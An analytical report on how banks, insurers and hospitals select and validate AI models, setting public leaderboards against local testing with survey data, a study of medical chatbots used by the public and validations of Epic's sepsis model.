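Hudson's attempt to rank models for each area of a bank is the most detailed effort to connect public scores with regulated work, and it shows that the connection is weak. Hudson sorts 452 benchmarks using a US Department of Labor list of 41 work activities. Only 24 of these activities have a public benchmark. The other 17 are mostly physical and managerial, including negotiation and coaching.

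The ratings use the same formula as Arena's, with benchmark results in place of votes. On each benchmark that two models share, the model with the higher score wins the match, whether it leads by 20 percentage points or by 0.1. The rating for each area of banking is the average across the activities that Hudson assigns to it.

Trade banking and wholesale trading scores both depend on a single activity, analysing data, so each model gets the same score in both areas. The 87 benchmarks for that activity include school mathematics problems and several mathematics olympiads. A high score in trade banking therefore means that a model is good at quantitative reasoning, which is useful to know, but nobody has tested the model on a letter of credit. The score for "product specific fulfilment", a part of a bank's operations, depends entirely on "assisting and caring for others", whose benchmarks include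 tests of health conversations.

*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) identifies a related problem in tests where AI agents carry out whole tasks. A single overall score doesn't show which activities the work required and which were incidental to the test environment. The paper proposes that benchmark developers state the activity each task is meant to represent. This would help with mappings like Hudson's, which currently depend on one person's judgement of what each benchmark measures.

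Hudson checked the method's stability by weighting the benchmarks in four different ways. The rankings were very similar, with correlations above 0.90, so the choice of weights makes little difference. The study has no results from actual banking tasks, so it can't show that the rankings are right. Hudson doesn't claim that it does, and warns that a good average can hide an unacceptable result on one critical activity.

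### Models alone and models with users

The most direct test of whether benchmark scores predict performance in use comes from healthcare. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care they needed, from self-care to an ambulance. Doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

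When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at naming the level of care and worse at naming conditions.

Information got lost in both directions between users and models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that the user's first message left out important details in 16. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition at least about two thirds of the time, but many users left it out of their answers. The models were also sensitive to wording. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but one was told to seek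 emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The researchers then checked whether a benchmark could have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions as their scenarios from MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. Replacing the human participants with a language model playing the patient didn't help much. The simulated patients did better than real people, and their results predicted the real ones only weakly for the level of care and not at all for the conditions.

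This is strong evidence that a high exam score doesn't make a chatbot safe to offer to patients, but weaker evidence about rankings. The study included only three models, too few to show whether the first model on a leaderboard would serve patients better than the fiftieth. The correlation is across 30 combinations of model and scenario, so it mostly shows that a model's exam score on, say, gallstones is a poor guide to how its users will handle a case of gallstones. The models date from 2024, and the participants were acting out a scenario rather than feeling ill. Newer models may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues expect them to score higher on benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people using them will do better.

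Even with professional users, a model may perform worse in use than when tested alone. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

### What a ranking is still good for

Rankings remain useful for ruling out weak models. In mid-November, 200 points separated the leader on Arena from roughly the 255th model, a gap at which voters would prefer the leader about three times in four. Luck or selective submission could not plausibly produce a gap that large. The weakest model in Kelly and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, got 68.7% of the simple questions right on a single try and was consistently right on only 18.6% of the groups, so the single-try score alone was enough to identify it as weak. A bank can do this screening in an afternoon at no cost,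 before signing a contract with any supplier.

Rankings also help buyers check vendors' sales claims. Hudson notes that the results vendors supply may be selective or may not be comparable with competitors' results. Collections of public scores provide a weaker check because many of the scores come from vendors. Hudson's own data combine vendors' figures with independent ones, and Hudson verified neither.

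Nobody seems to have published a comparison of public scores with a bank's, insurer's or hospital's own test results across many models. The firms have some of the necessary data. For example, any bank that has tested eight models on its old complaints could compare their error rates with their public ratings on the day of the test.

Such a comparison could mislead if the bank took all eight models from the top of the leaderboard. Their ratings would differ by perhaps 30 points, with margins of error of 5 or 10 points each. The correlation would probably be low even if the ranking separated good models from bad ones very well, just as height predicts little about scoring among professional basketball players. To find out how well the ranking works as a filter, the bank would have to spend some of its testing budget on models it expects to reject.

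## How do banks and insurers choose and test models?

Surveys of banks and insurers cover the firms' model suppliers and controls in detail, but include very little on why a firm picked one model over another. Most firms seem to choose among a handful of large AI companies. They routinely measure the accuracy of older, predictive models, but their checks on generative AI and checks for bias are less consistent.

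### A small group of suppliers

The widest survey is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Between October 2025 and January 2026, 628 organisations completed its online questionnaires: 149 established financial institutions, such as banks and insurers; 203 fintechs (technology-based financial companies), most with 500 employees or fewer; 146 AI vendors; and 130 regulators.

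The Cambridge team recruited respondents through partner organisations, direct contact and LinkedIn. It warns that firms already interested in AI were probably more likely to reply. Small firms are also over-represented. Of the 352 financial firms, 129 had fewer than 50 employees and only 19 had more than 50,000, so the results provide little evidence about the largest banks.

The survey included a question about which companies' foundation models each firm used, and firms could name several companies. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others adapt to their own tasks.

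| Supplier | Established institutions | Fintechs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 64% | 85% |
| Google | 47% | 64% |
| Anthropic | 24% | 42% |
| Microsoft | 24% | 15% |
| Meta | 20% | 20% |
| DeepSeek | 10% | 19% |
| Amazon | 9% | 13% |
| No foundation model | 9% | 2% |

Most firms use more than one supplier. Among those that used any foundation model, established institutions named about 2.4 of the ten suppliers in the Cambridge chart on average, and fintechs named about three. A typical bank can therefore move a task to another supplier's model without signing a new contract, although it would still have to test the replacement.

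Public rankings play a smaller role than the length of Arena's list suggests, because a bank with contracts with OpenAI and Google will mostly compare the few models those companies sell. It might use a ranking to choose between their best models or to decide whether a cheaper version is good enough. A model from an unfamiliar company could top the list without the bank considering it.

The survey does not show why OpenAI leads. OpenAI's models may have suited the firms' work best, but the company was also early to market, and staff may have asked for a product they already used at home. Microsoft is the only supplier in the table that established institutions use more than fintechs do. The questionnaire gave the small Phi models as the example for Microsoft, but some respondents may have selected Microsoft because they use its office software.

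Cost seems to matter too. Google, Meta and DeepSeek all had larger shares among firms in emerging and developing economies than among those in rich ones. DeepSeek's share was 18% in emerging and developing economies and 11% in rich ones. The Cambridge team notes that models with openly available weights, which a firm can run on its own computers, can lower costs for institutions with less money.

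### Who is available to do the testing?

About 63% of the financial firms in the Cambridge survey build internal workflows on outside models, so they can test each part of a workflow as well as the whole. Larger firms are more likely to have the staff to do this. Among firms with fewer than 50 employees that answered the question, 38% had one person dedicated to AI, and another 48% had between two and five. Among larger firms, 68% had at least six.

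If a firm has only one AI specialist, no one on its technical staff can validate its models independently, because the specialist would be checking their own work. The firm can hire a consultant, ask a manager with less technical knowledge to do the validation, or trust the vendor.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) convene the Artificial Intelligence Consortium, a group of financial firms, technology companies and academics whose members expect small firms to rely on vendors. According to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members thought that smaller firms adopt AI faster, are less willing to build models themselves and are more comfortable with outside products, and that the pressure to move quickly can make it hard for them to build up governance and expertise. These impressions come mostly from people at large institutions, including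 HSBC, JP Morgan and Lloyds, though one member came from Allica Bank and another from Starling.

In the Cambridge survey, two thirds of the AI vendors said it takes six months or less to go from the start of procurement to full integration with a client's systems, and one third said three months or less. The 11% that reported more than a year mostly served insurers or sold specialised products in highly regulated fields. Vendors have an interest in making their products sound easy to install, and some sell simple tools. But three months leaves little time for a security review, a contract, a test on the firm's own records and an independent validation.

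### Bought systems and partial understanding

The Bank of England and the FCA, which supervise UK financial firms, surveyed them about AI in 2019, 2022 and 2024. The third survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), had 118 respondents, including 50 UK banks, 18 international banks and 19 insurers. Outside companies had supplied a third of the AI uses that firms reported, up from 17% in 2022. The top three model providers accounted for 44% of all providers that firms named, up from 18%.

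Human resources departments bought the largest share of their AI from outside, at 65%, followed by risk and compliance departments, at 64%. Risk and compliance departments also help to decide whether other departments' models are safe to use.

Of the firms, 46% said they had a "partial understanding" of the AI they used and 34% said they had a "complete understanding". Understanding was partial mainly because firms knew less about third-party models than about those they had built themselves. The firms assessed themselves, and those that claimed complete understanding may have thought about the question less.

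The fourth edition of the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) came out on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms took part in the survey and 105 completed the full questionnaire. Third parties supplied 39% of AI systems. They supplied 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material, meaning those with the greatest effect on customers, finances or decisions, up from 35% two years earlier.

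More than half of the most important systems therefore came from outside. Only 24% of firms said they deeply understood the third-party systems they used, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), summarising a *Financial Times* story. The Chinese word for what these assurances covered can mean either safety or security, which involve very different tests. For example, a certificate showing that a vendor protects its servers is no evidence that its model summarises complaints correctly.

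The 81% figure is the best available estimate of how financial firms weigh vendors' assurances against their own testing. Some of those firms may rely mainly on a vendor's assurances and still try the product on a few hundred old cases. The 24% can't be compared with the 34% from 2024 to show a decline, because the earlier question covered all of a firm's AI, including systems it had built itself.

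Firms were much more likely to have a policy than a testing routine. DIGIT reports that 94% of firms that completed the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. Only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and similar shares reported periodic reviews and leakage testing, which presumably checks whether a system reveals confidential data. A bank can write one policy for all its systems but has to keep monitoring each of them.

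Participation in the survey was voluntary, according to the law firm Burges Salmon (2026), so firms with poor controls may have stayed away. The true share of firms that monitor their systems could therefore be lower than half. The FCA also found gaps in monitoring, weak oversight and unclear accountability, according to Wraight (2026) in *Data Quality for AI Governance*. It reported these findings in *AI in financial services* (2026), a paper on good and poor practice published in October, which draws on its supervision and its testing programmes for firms.

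### Testing a prediction and testing a summary

In the 2024 UK survey of AI in finance, gradient boosting was the most common type of model, at 32% of reported uses, compared with 10% for transformers, the type behind chatbots. A gradient boosting model combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Banks and insurers can use such models to estimate, for example, how likely a payment is to be fraudulent or how much a driver will claim.

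No public leaderboard covers a bank's fraud model, because the bank trained it on its own customers' payments and nobody else has a copy. The bank has to test the model itself, using well-established methods. Suppose a model checks 10,000 card payments, of which 80 are fraudulent. It flags 50 payments, and 40 of these are fraudulent. Its precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, is 80%. Its recall, the share of frauds that it catches, is 50%. Its overall accuracy is 99.5%, but a model that never flagged anything would still score 99.2% because so few payments are fraudulent.

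In 2024, 88% of the UK firms that used AI tracked measures of this kind, 72% tracked robustness and stability, and 81% used some method to explain why a model had reached a result. The most popular method was feature importance, which ranks the inputs by how much they affect the predictions. Another method, Shapley values, shows how much each input contributed to a single prediction, so a bank can see how much a customer's missed payments raised the risk score and how much a steady income lowered it.

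These methods need a known answer and a manageable list of inputs, and the complaints assistant has neither. A complaint has many acceptable summaries, and two handlers may disagree about whether a missing detail matters. The input is thirty pages of free text, and ranking the words by importance would not show a validator whether the summary was fair to the customer. Someone has to read the summaries, or the bank has to build another model to grade them and then check that model's grades.

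By 2026, generative AI made up 56% of the AI systems that UK firms reported. In 2024, foundation models, the closest category, made up 17% of uses. This change may help explain why 88% of firms tracked accuracy in 2024 but only about half reported ongoing monitoring in 2026, since a firm can have a good routine for checking its fraud model and nothing comparable for systems it bought in the past year. The questions and respondents differed, so the figures don't show that firms have become less careful.

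Errors also do more harm in some uses than in others. In 2024, firms rated 71% of their foundation model uses as low in importance, and in 2026 most AI agents supported human decisions. About 16% of the firms that completed the full survey used agents for automated messages to customers, and 34% either did so or planned to. No more than 9% used agents, or expected to within a year, for sensitive actions such as starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. A bank can reasonably test a tool that drafts internal emails less thoroughly than one that writes to customers, so some of the gaps in monitoring may reflect a sensible use of staff time.

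### Why validation is slow

In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables on what was holding firms back from adopting AI. One was for smaller and UK-focused banks, one for the largest international banks and one for insurers. Its summary (Bank of England, 2026) names no speakers and gives no numbers, so it shows which complaints came up but not how many firms shared them.

Participants said that risk departments approach AI cautiously, which may delay its release, but they disagreed about whether this much caution was right. They attributed it partly to a shortage of people who understand the technology and partly to a wish to prove to supervisors that the firm had met every expectation. That wish can lead teams to produce paperwork that adds little to safety, but it can also lead them to run tests they would otherwise have skipped.

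Several participants thought firms could not keep validating models in the usual way as generative AI and agents spread. Validators traditionally try to understand how a model turns its inputs into its outputs, which is hard but possible for a pricing formula with 40 inputs. Participants considered this neither feasible nor fully effective for the most complex models, and several wanted firms to rely more on testing what the whole system does, monitoring it and limiting what it can do.

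This would bring banks' practice closer to deployment-specific testing. It would also suit buyers of outside products, who can measure a system's results even when the vendor won't disclose how the model works. But a test covers only the cases someone thought to include. A validator who sees that a credit model relies on postcodes has a reason to look for discrimination, while one who sees only the results has to think of comparing them across groups.

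The participants did not ask for detailed rules on testing, and most saw no need yet for guidance specific to AI. Several praised the Bank's existing principles on model risk as pragmatic. But some wanted supervisors to share examples of good and bad practice, which suggests that firms were unsure how much testing was enough.

Contract negotiations also caused delays because AI vendors varied in how well they knew the requirements that regulated firms must meet. Several participants suggested that the Bank bring financial and technology companies together to agree on minimum standards for vendors. Some also expected changing suppliers to become harder once AI agents were part of a firm's main processes. The average established institution uses 2.4 suppliers, but having several offers less protection if each one runs a different process and none can easily take over another's.

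Updates also put earlier test results out of date. Members of the AI Consortium said that firms have limited knowledge of a vendor's model design, performance changes and update schedule, and that changes often arrive at short notice. Suppose the bank with the complaints assistant spends ten weeks on validation and its supplier replaces the model every six months. The bank would be using an unvalidated model for ten of every 26 weeks, unless it could delay the update or switch the assistant off. A quick set of tests that the bank can repeat after each change would be more useful here than a long report.

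### Morgan Stanley's tests

Morgan Stanley built such a set of tests for an assistant that helps its financial advisers find and summarise the bank's research and internal documents. The assistant runs on an OpenAI model. According to OpenAI's account of the project, advisers and the staff who wrote the model's instructions graded its summaries for accuracy and coherence, and the team used the grades to improve the instructions. The bank also runs a set of sample questions every day to check whether any answers have got worse, which programmers call regression testing.

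This testing is close to what the complaints department would need, and it doesn't depend on a public ranking. The people grading the answers know the work, the questions resemble those real users ask, and the daily run should catch an update that makes the assistant worse.

But OpenAI sells the model and published the story to attract other customers. According to the story, more than 98% of adviser teams use the assistant, which shows that advisers find it useful but not how often it is wrong. The story gives no error rate and no threshold that the assistant had to meet before release. Morgan Stanley was already working with OpenAI when the story begins, so readers can't tell whether the bank's tests would have led it to choose a competitor's model.

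Hudson's proposal at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia is still the best evidence on how a bank chooses models. Its second stage is a test written for the task, and Morgan Stanley's method would fit that stage. No published account describes one bank going from a shortlist to such a test.

### Insurers

In the 2024 UK survey, 18 of the 19 insurers that responded (95%) already used AI, the highest share of any sector. International banks were close behind at 94%. The three areas where firms most often rated their AI uses as highly important were general insurance (such as car and home cover), retail banking, and risk and compliance.

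The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), a body of US state insurance supervisors, has surveyed four kinds of insurer. Some 88% of car insurers, 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers used AI or machine learning, or planned to use or explore it. Of the health insurers, which NAIC surveyed last, 84% said they already used it, a stricter measure than for the other three. The EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, found a similar gap between types of insurance. It reported in 2024 that half of non-life insurers and about a quarter of life insurers used AI.

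A car insurer handles many small claims a year and soon finds out whether a prediction was right, while a life insurer may wait decades. This difference affects how insurers test models as much as whether they adopt them. A car insurer can take last year's policies, use the model to predict the claims and compare the predictions with what it paid. A life insurer that did the same would have very few deaths to compare and would have to rely on older customers whose circumstances differed from those of people buying policies today.

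Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables said that some insurers hear from a customer only at the yearly renewal or when there is a claim, whereas a bank sees every payment. An insurer may therefore have too few records to validate a model well on its own customers, and be more tempted to rely on the vendor's results instead, even if those came from another insurer's customers.

Accuracy tests can also miss unfair treatment. Suppose a health insurer's model selects requests for extra review before the insurer agrees to pay, and it selects 8% of requests from one ethnic group and 12% from another. If the model learned from reviewers who treated the second group more harshly, it could predict rejections equally well for both groups and still be unfair. To find the problem, the insurer must compare the groups' selection rates and check whether medical differences explain the gap, which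 requires data on ethnicity.

Nearly a third of the health insurers in NAIC's survey did not regularly test their models for bias. That is a large share, given that these models can affect whether people receive care. The figure would include any insurer that tested thoroughly before release but never again, and it doesn't measure how good the other insurers' tests are.

In the Cambridge survey, which covers finance as a whole, about two thirds of firms were not monitoring their AI for bias or discrimination. That looks worse than the result for health insurers, but the two are not directly comparable. The Cambridge respondents include payment companies and small fintechs, and the most common uses were internal, such as automating processes and writing software, where there may be no customers to treat unfairly.

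A survey's wording matters as much as its sample. In the 2024 UK survey, made up largely of banks, 34% of firms had AI-specific practices for data ethics, bias and fairness, and another 40% covered these subjects with general practices. Together, 74% had some kind of practice, but a paragraph on fairness in a data policy would probably count as one, and that is not a test. The Cambridge report's figures on explanation are similarly puzzling. Half of the financial firms said they had adopted methods for explaining AI decisions, yet only 79 of 352 listed explainable AI among the technologies they used.

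How banks and insurers choose and test models seems to depend more on whether the model is predictive or generative than on the industry. Both industries have long experience of checking predictions against results, and both sent people to the Bank's roundtables. The clearest difference is that banks have more data on each customer. The surveys don't report the two industries' testing of generative AI separately, so they can't show which is better at it.

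### What the surveys asked about rankings

None of the published results from these surveys show what share of banks or insurers consult a public leaderboard. This is unsurprising for some of the surveys, because NAIC published its findings on car insurers in 2022, the year before Arena opened, and public leaderboards don't include the predictive models that insurers use to set prices or detect fraud. The Cambridge questionnaire included a question about which companies' models a firm used, but its results on suppliers don't include reasons for the choice. DIGIT's account of the 2026 UK survey covers suppliers, agents, risks and controls, but not how firms compared models.

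The 2024 UK survey came closest to asking about rankings. It asked firms how evaluating and integrating third-party AI differed from the same work for other technology, so firms could have mentioned rankings in their answers. In its two-sentence summary of the replies, the Bank of England reported that some firms used their existing procedures and some added conditions specific to AI. The summary does not specify those conditions, which could have included a place in Arena's top ten or a month of tests on a bank's own complaints.

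## How do hospitals choose and test models?

US hospitals often get AI from the company that supplies their electronic health record, the software that holds patients' charts. The supplier may add a feature that warns of infections or predicts missed appointments. The hospital then has few models to compare and little use for a leaderboard.

A hospital can test a model on its own patients. Evidence about such testing is better for hospitals than for banks because the American Hospital Association surveys US hospitals about their information technology, and its 2023 and 2024 questionnaires covered the testing of predictive models. These models estimate, for example, how likely a patient is to fall or need readmission.

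### How many hospitals test on their own patients?

In January 2025, Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues published an analysis in *Health Affairs* of the 2023 survey answers from 2,425 hospitals. McDill (2025) reports in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* that about 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% tested them for bias.

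Testing was less common at hospitals with low profit margins, at independent hospitals and at those that had built no models of their own. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, 79% of the hospitals with predictive models had some from their electronic health record supplier, and 24% had only that supplier's models. Nong's team thinks hospitals that build models test more because building and testing need similar skills. A hospital that buys all its models may have no staff who can build or test them.

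The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists other reasons the researchers suggested for the lack of testing. Testing costs money and brings no financial reward, and some hospitals may underestimate the possible harm or believe that nobody requires a test. These are plausible guesses, because the survey covered what hospitals had tested but not why they skipped tests.

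Hospitals were also less likely to test models used for billing and outpatient follow-up than those used for inpatient care. But administrative models can do harm. Clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco, recognised this when they examined a scheduling tool in their record system. The tool used details such as ethnicity, financial class and body mass index to predict which patients would miss appointments, and double-booked their slots. If both patients came, each got less time with the clinician. As with the health insurer's model that learned from harsh reviewers, an accuracy test might have missed this problem. The health system chose to offer flexible hours, video visits and help with transport instead.

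In 2024, 71% of hospitals had predictive AI in their record system, up from 66%, according to ONC, the US government's office for health information technology (*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, 2025). The table shows how many of those hospitals tested it on local data.

| Type of test | Any models, 2023 | All or most models, 2023 | Any models, 2024 | All or most models, 2024 |
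|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 63% | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 44% | 74% | 57% |
| Checks after launch | no data | no data | 79% | 58% |

The 2023 figures for "all or most models" nearly match those in *Health Affairs*, so Nong's team probably counted only hospitals that tested all or most of their models. A hospital that had tested three of its eight models for bias would then be among the 56% that appeared not to test for it. By 2024, hospitals were testing more of their models, but the share that tested any had barely changed.

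In 2024, about 3% of respondents said their hospital hadn't tested its models for accuracy, and about 5% said it hadn't tested them for bias. Another 15% didn't know whether anyone had tested for accuracy, and 21% didn't know about bias. The respondent is typically the chief information officer, and a test that person has never heard of probably had little influence on whether the hospital used the model.

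Nong told the Association of Health Care Journalists that her team wanted to see whether the divide between well-resourced and poorer hospitals was growing. It was growing on one measure, the share of hospitals that tested all or most models for accuracy. Between 2023 and 2024, that share rose from 66% to 76% among hospitals in multi-hospital systems and went from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals. Some of the difference may come from the wording of the question, which accepted data from "your hospital or health system". A small branch hospital could therefore answer yes because of a test on patients at the main hospital.

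Hospitals that rely on their record supplier don't always test less. Among customers of Epic, the market leader, 80% tested all or most models for accuracy, compared with 52% of other suppliers' customers. Epic's customers are more often large hospitals with money to spend, but the company also gives them evaluation tools, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health IT news and digital transformation trends*. Hospitals can still use these tools to test models on data from their own patients, but the supplier then helps decide what they measure.

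### What counts as an evaluation?

UPMC's *Validation and Trust*, a survey from August 2026, reports a much higher figure, with 92% of health systems saying they evaluate outside AI tools before using them. UPMC, a large American health system, carried out the survey with KLAS Research, which collects customers' ratings of healthcare technology.

The evaluations counted in the 92% ranged from formal protocols to limited pilots and other informal approaches. A hospital could truthfully say it had evaluated a tool if six doctors had tried it for a month and liked it. The American Hospital Association's question was much stricter because it specified local data and gave sensitivity and specificity as examples of accuracy measures.

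The 92% and 61% figures also count different things. In 2023, about 80% of hospitals had tested at least one model for accuracy, but the 61% figure leaves out those that tested only some of their models. This accounts for roughly 19 of the 31 percentage points between the two figures. Differences in date, product and sample could explain the remaining 12 or so. Many of the tools in UPMC's survey write clinical notes, and a hospital can try one of those without a statistician.

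UPMC surveyed only "more than two dozen" leaders. Four of its percentages, including the 92%, fit a sample of exactly 25 people, in which 92% would be 23 people. Even if the sample were random, the true share could plausibly be between 74% and 99%. People who answer a survey about AI governance probably work at hospitals that have some. Only 44% of respondents, about 11 people, had a dedicated platform or environment for testing AI. UPMC has a reason to draw attention to this figure, because the same page promotes Ahavi, its own platform for testing AI on patient data.

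The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* reports on a survey of hospitals that used AI to read medical images in 2022. Of those with tools cleared by the Food and Drug Administration, 26% tested every tool on sample images from their own patients, 26% piloted every tool before using it widely, and 28% always consulted other institutions that already used the tool. Consulting another hospital is sensible, but its experience with a tool reflects its own patients, who may differ.

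### Why the same model does better in one hospital than another

A model that is as accurate as its vendor advertised can still be much less useful in a hospital where the condition it detects is rarer. For example, a model with 80% sensitivity, which fraud teams call recall, flags 80 of every 100 patients who have the condition. If its specificity is 90%, it correctly ignores 90 of every 100 patients who don't have the condition and raises a false alarm for the other ten.

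In a hospital where 10% of patients have the condition, 1,000 patients include 100 who have it and 900 who don't. The model flags 80 of the first group and 90 of the second, so 80 of its 170 alerts, or 47%, are correct. In a hospital where 2% have the condition, the model flags 16 of 20 patients with it and 98 of 980 without it. Only 16 of 114 alerts are correct, or 14%. The general formula is:

share of alerts that are correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

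Nurses in the second hospital would answer about six false alarms for each real case, and might start to ignore the alerts. The vendor could not have told them to expect this many false alarms without knowing the condition's prevalence, which is the share of the hospital's patients who have it.

Sensitivity and specificity can also differ between hospitals. Patients at one hospital may be sicker or more likely to have several illnesses at once, and one laboratory may return blood results in twenty minutes while another takes two hours.

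### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of a hospital checking a supplier's model concerns sepsis, a condition in which an infection causes organs to fail. Early treatment saves lives. Epic released a model in 2018 that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019 and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's model achieved 0.63, substantially worse than the company had reported.

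Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It raised alerts for 6,971 hospitalisations, of which only about 12% involved sepsis. The alerts could have helped few patients, because doctors had often acted already. The model flagged just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic's figures may still have been correct. One of the researchers said the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic used billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to matter to patients. A hospital that compares its results with a vendor's therefore has to check what each counted as a case.

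Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient boosting, which banks often use to detect fraud, and a hospital can adjust the model to data from its own past patients before using it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had all made this adjustment. They set the alert threshold at each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

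| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site and every threshold. Its area under the curve and specificity were highest at MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland. Yet a smaller share of its alerts were correct there than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common. By the formula above, if sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, about half of the alerts there would have been correct.

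The thresholds are a more practical problem. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and it could only have learned this by checking its own data. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases for this reason, compared with 10% of Emory's, so the real-world results are worse than the table suggests.

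The old version, which ran silently during the same study, also varied by site, with an area under the curve ranging from 0.65 to 0.84. The 2021 study used a different definition of sepsis, but its result of 0.63 looks like the low end of a wide range. The model may have worked fairly well at some of the hospitals that dropped it after reading about Michigan's experience. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

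Even at a single hospital, the result depends on what the tester counts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed the new version on 31,951 hospitalisations in two ways. The area under the curve was 0.86 when they took each patient's highest score before sepsis began, and 0.62 when they counted every score separately. A vendor can truthfully quote the higher figure, which suits a hospital that wants to put patients on a watch list once, but the lower figure is closer to the experience of a nurse who sees each new alert.

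These studies measure how well the model predicts, not whether its use improves survival, and Wong and colleagues did not examine deaths. They note that new alerts may change when doctors order tests and antibiotics, which would affect the results. They still recommend that any hospital using the model check it locally, and the different thresholds at the four health systems strongly support this recommendation.

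### How hospitals pick note-writing tools

Hospitals have more choice with generative AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals in the 2025 survey used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI. The most common generative AI tool, which 73% had, was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Among hospitals with generative AI, 85% had tools from companies other than their record supplier, 61% had tools from the record supplier and 29% had developed some themselves. The paper gives no figures on testing, so it does not show how many of these hospitals check the notes for errors.

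*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) covers hospitals that used generative AI in 2024 or planned to within a year. Hospitals that checked most of their predictive models for accuracy and bias and monitored them after launch were 12 percentage points less likely to have started using generative AI than those that did only one of these things. Hospitals that did none were slower too, so caution is only part of the explanation. Hospitals that had predictive models from their health-record supplier were 22 points more likely to have started, perhaps because the supplier also offered them generative AI.

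McLeod Health's *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* is the fullest published account of a purchase. McLeod used the KLAS and AVIA listings to find four vendors. Three of its doctors saw actors in 15 scripted visits, which included difficult accents, interruptions and relatives who contradicted the patient. The vendors had to hand over the notes immediately, without edits. A panel of 25 doctors, billing experts and other staff then ranked the notes without knowing which vendor had produced them. The top vendor got 57 points, and the next two got 44 and 25. McLeod had dropped the fourth over its price and contract terms.

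The vendor with the best notes lost in the next round, when the top two demonstrated how their products worked inside McLeod's Epic record system. Of the nearly 20 doctors who saw both demonstrations, 90% preferred the other vendor, whose product could also summarise charts and respond to spoken commands. McLeod's leaders considered the preference so clear that they cancelled a planned side-by-side trial.

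This may have been a good decision, since doctors won't use a tool that slows them down. But McLeod accepted worse notes for convenience without measuring how much worse they were. A ranking can't show whether the lower-ranked notes contained a serious error in one note in ten or one in a thousand. The 90-day pilot that followed measured time, revenue and satisfaction. Doctors spent 28% less time on notes, but the analysis included only 23 people and no control group, and McLeod had chosen doctors who were already among its most efficient. McLeod also set no fixed threshold for success.

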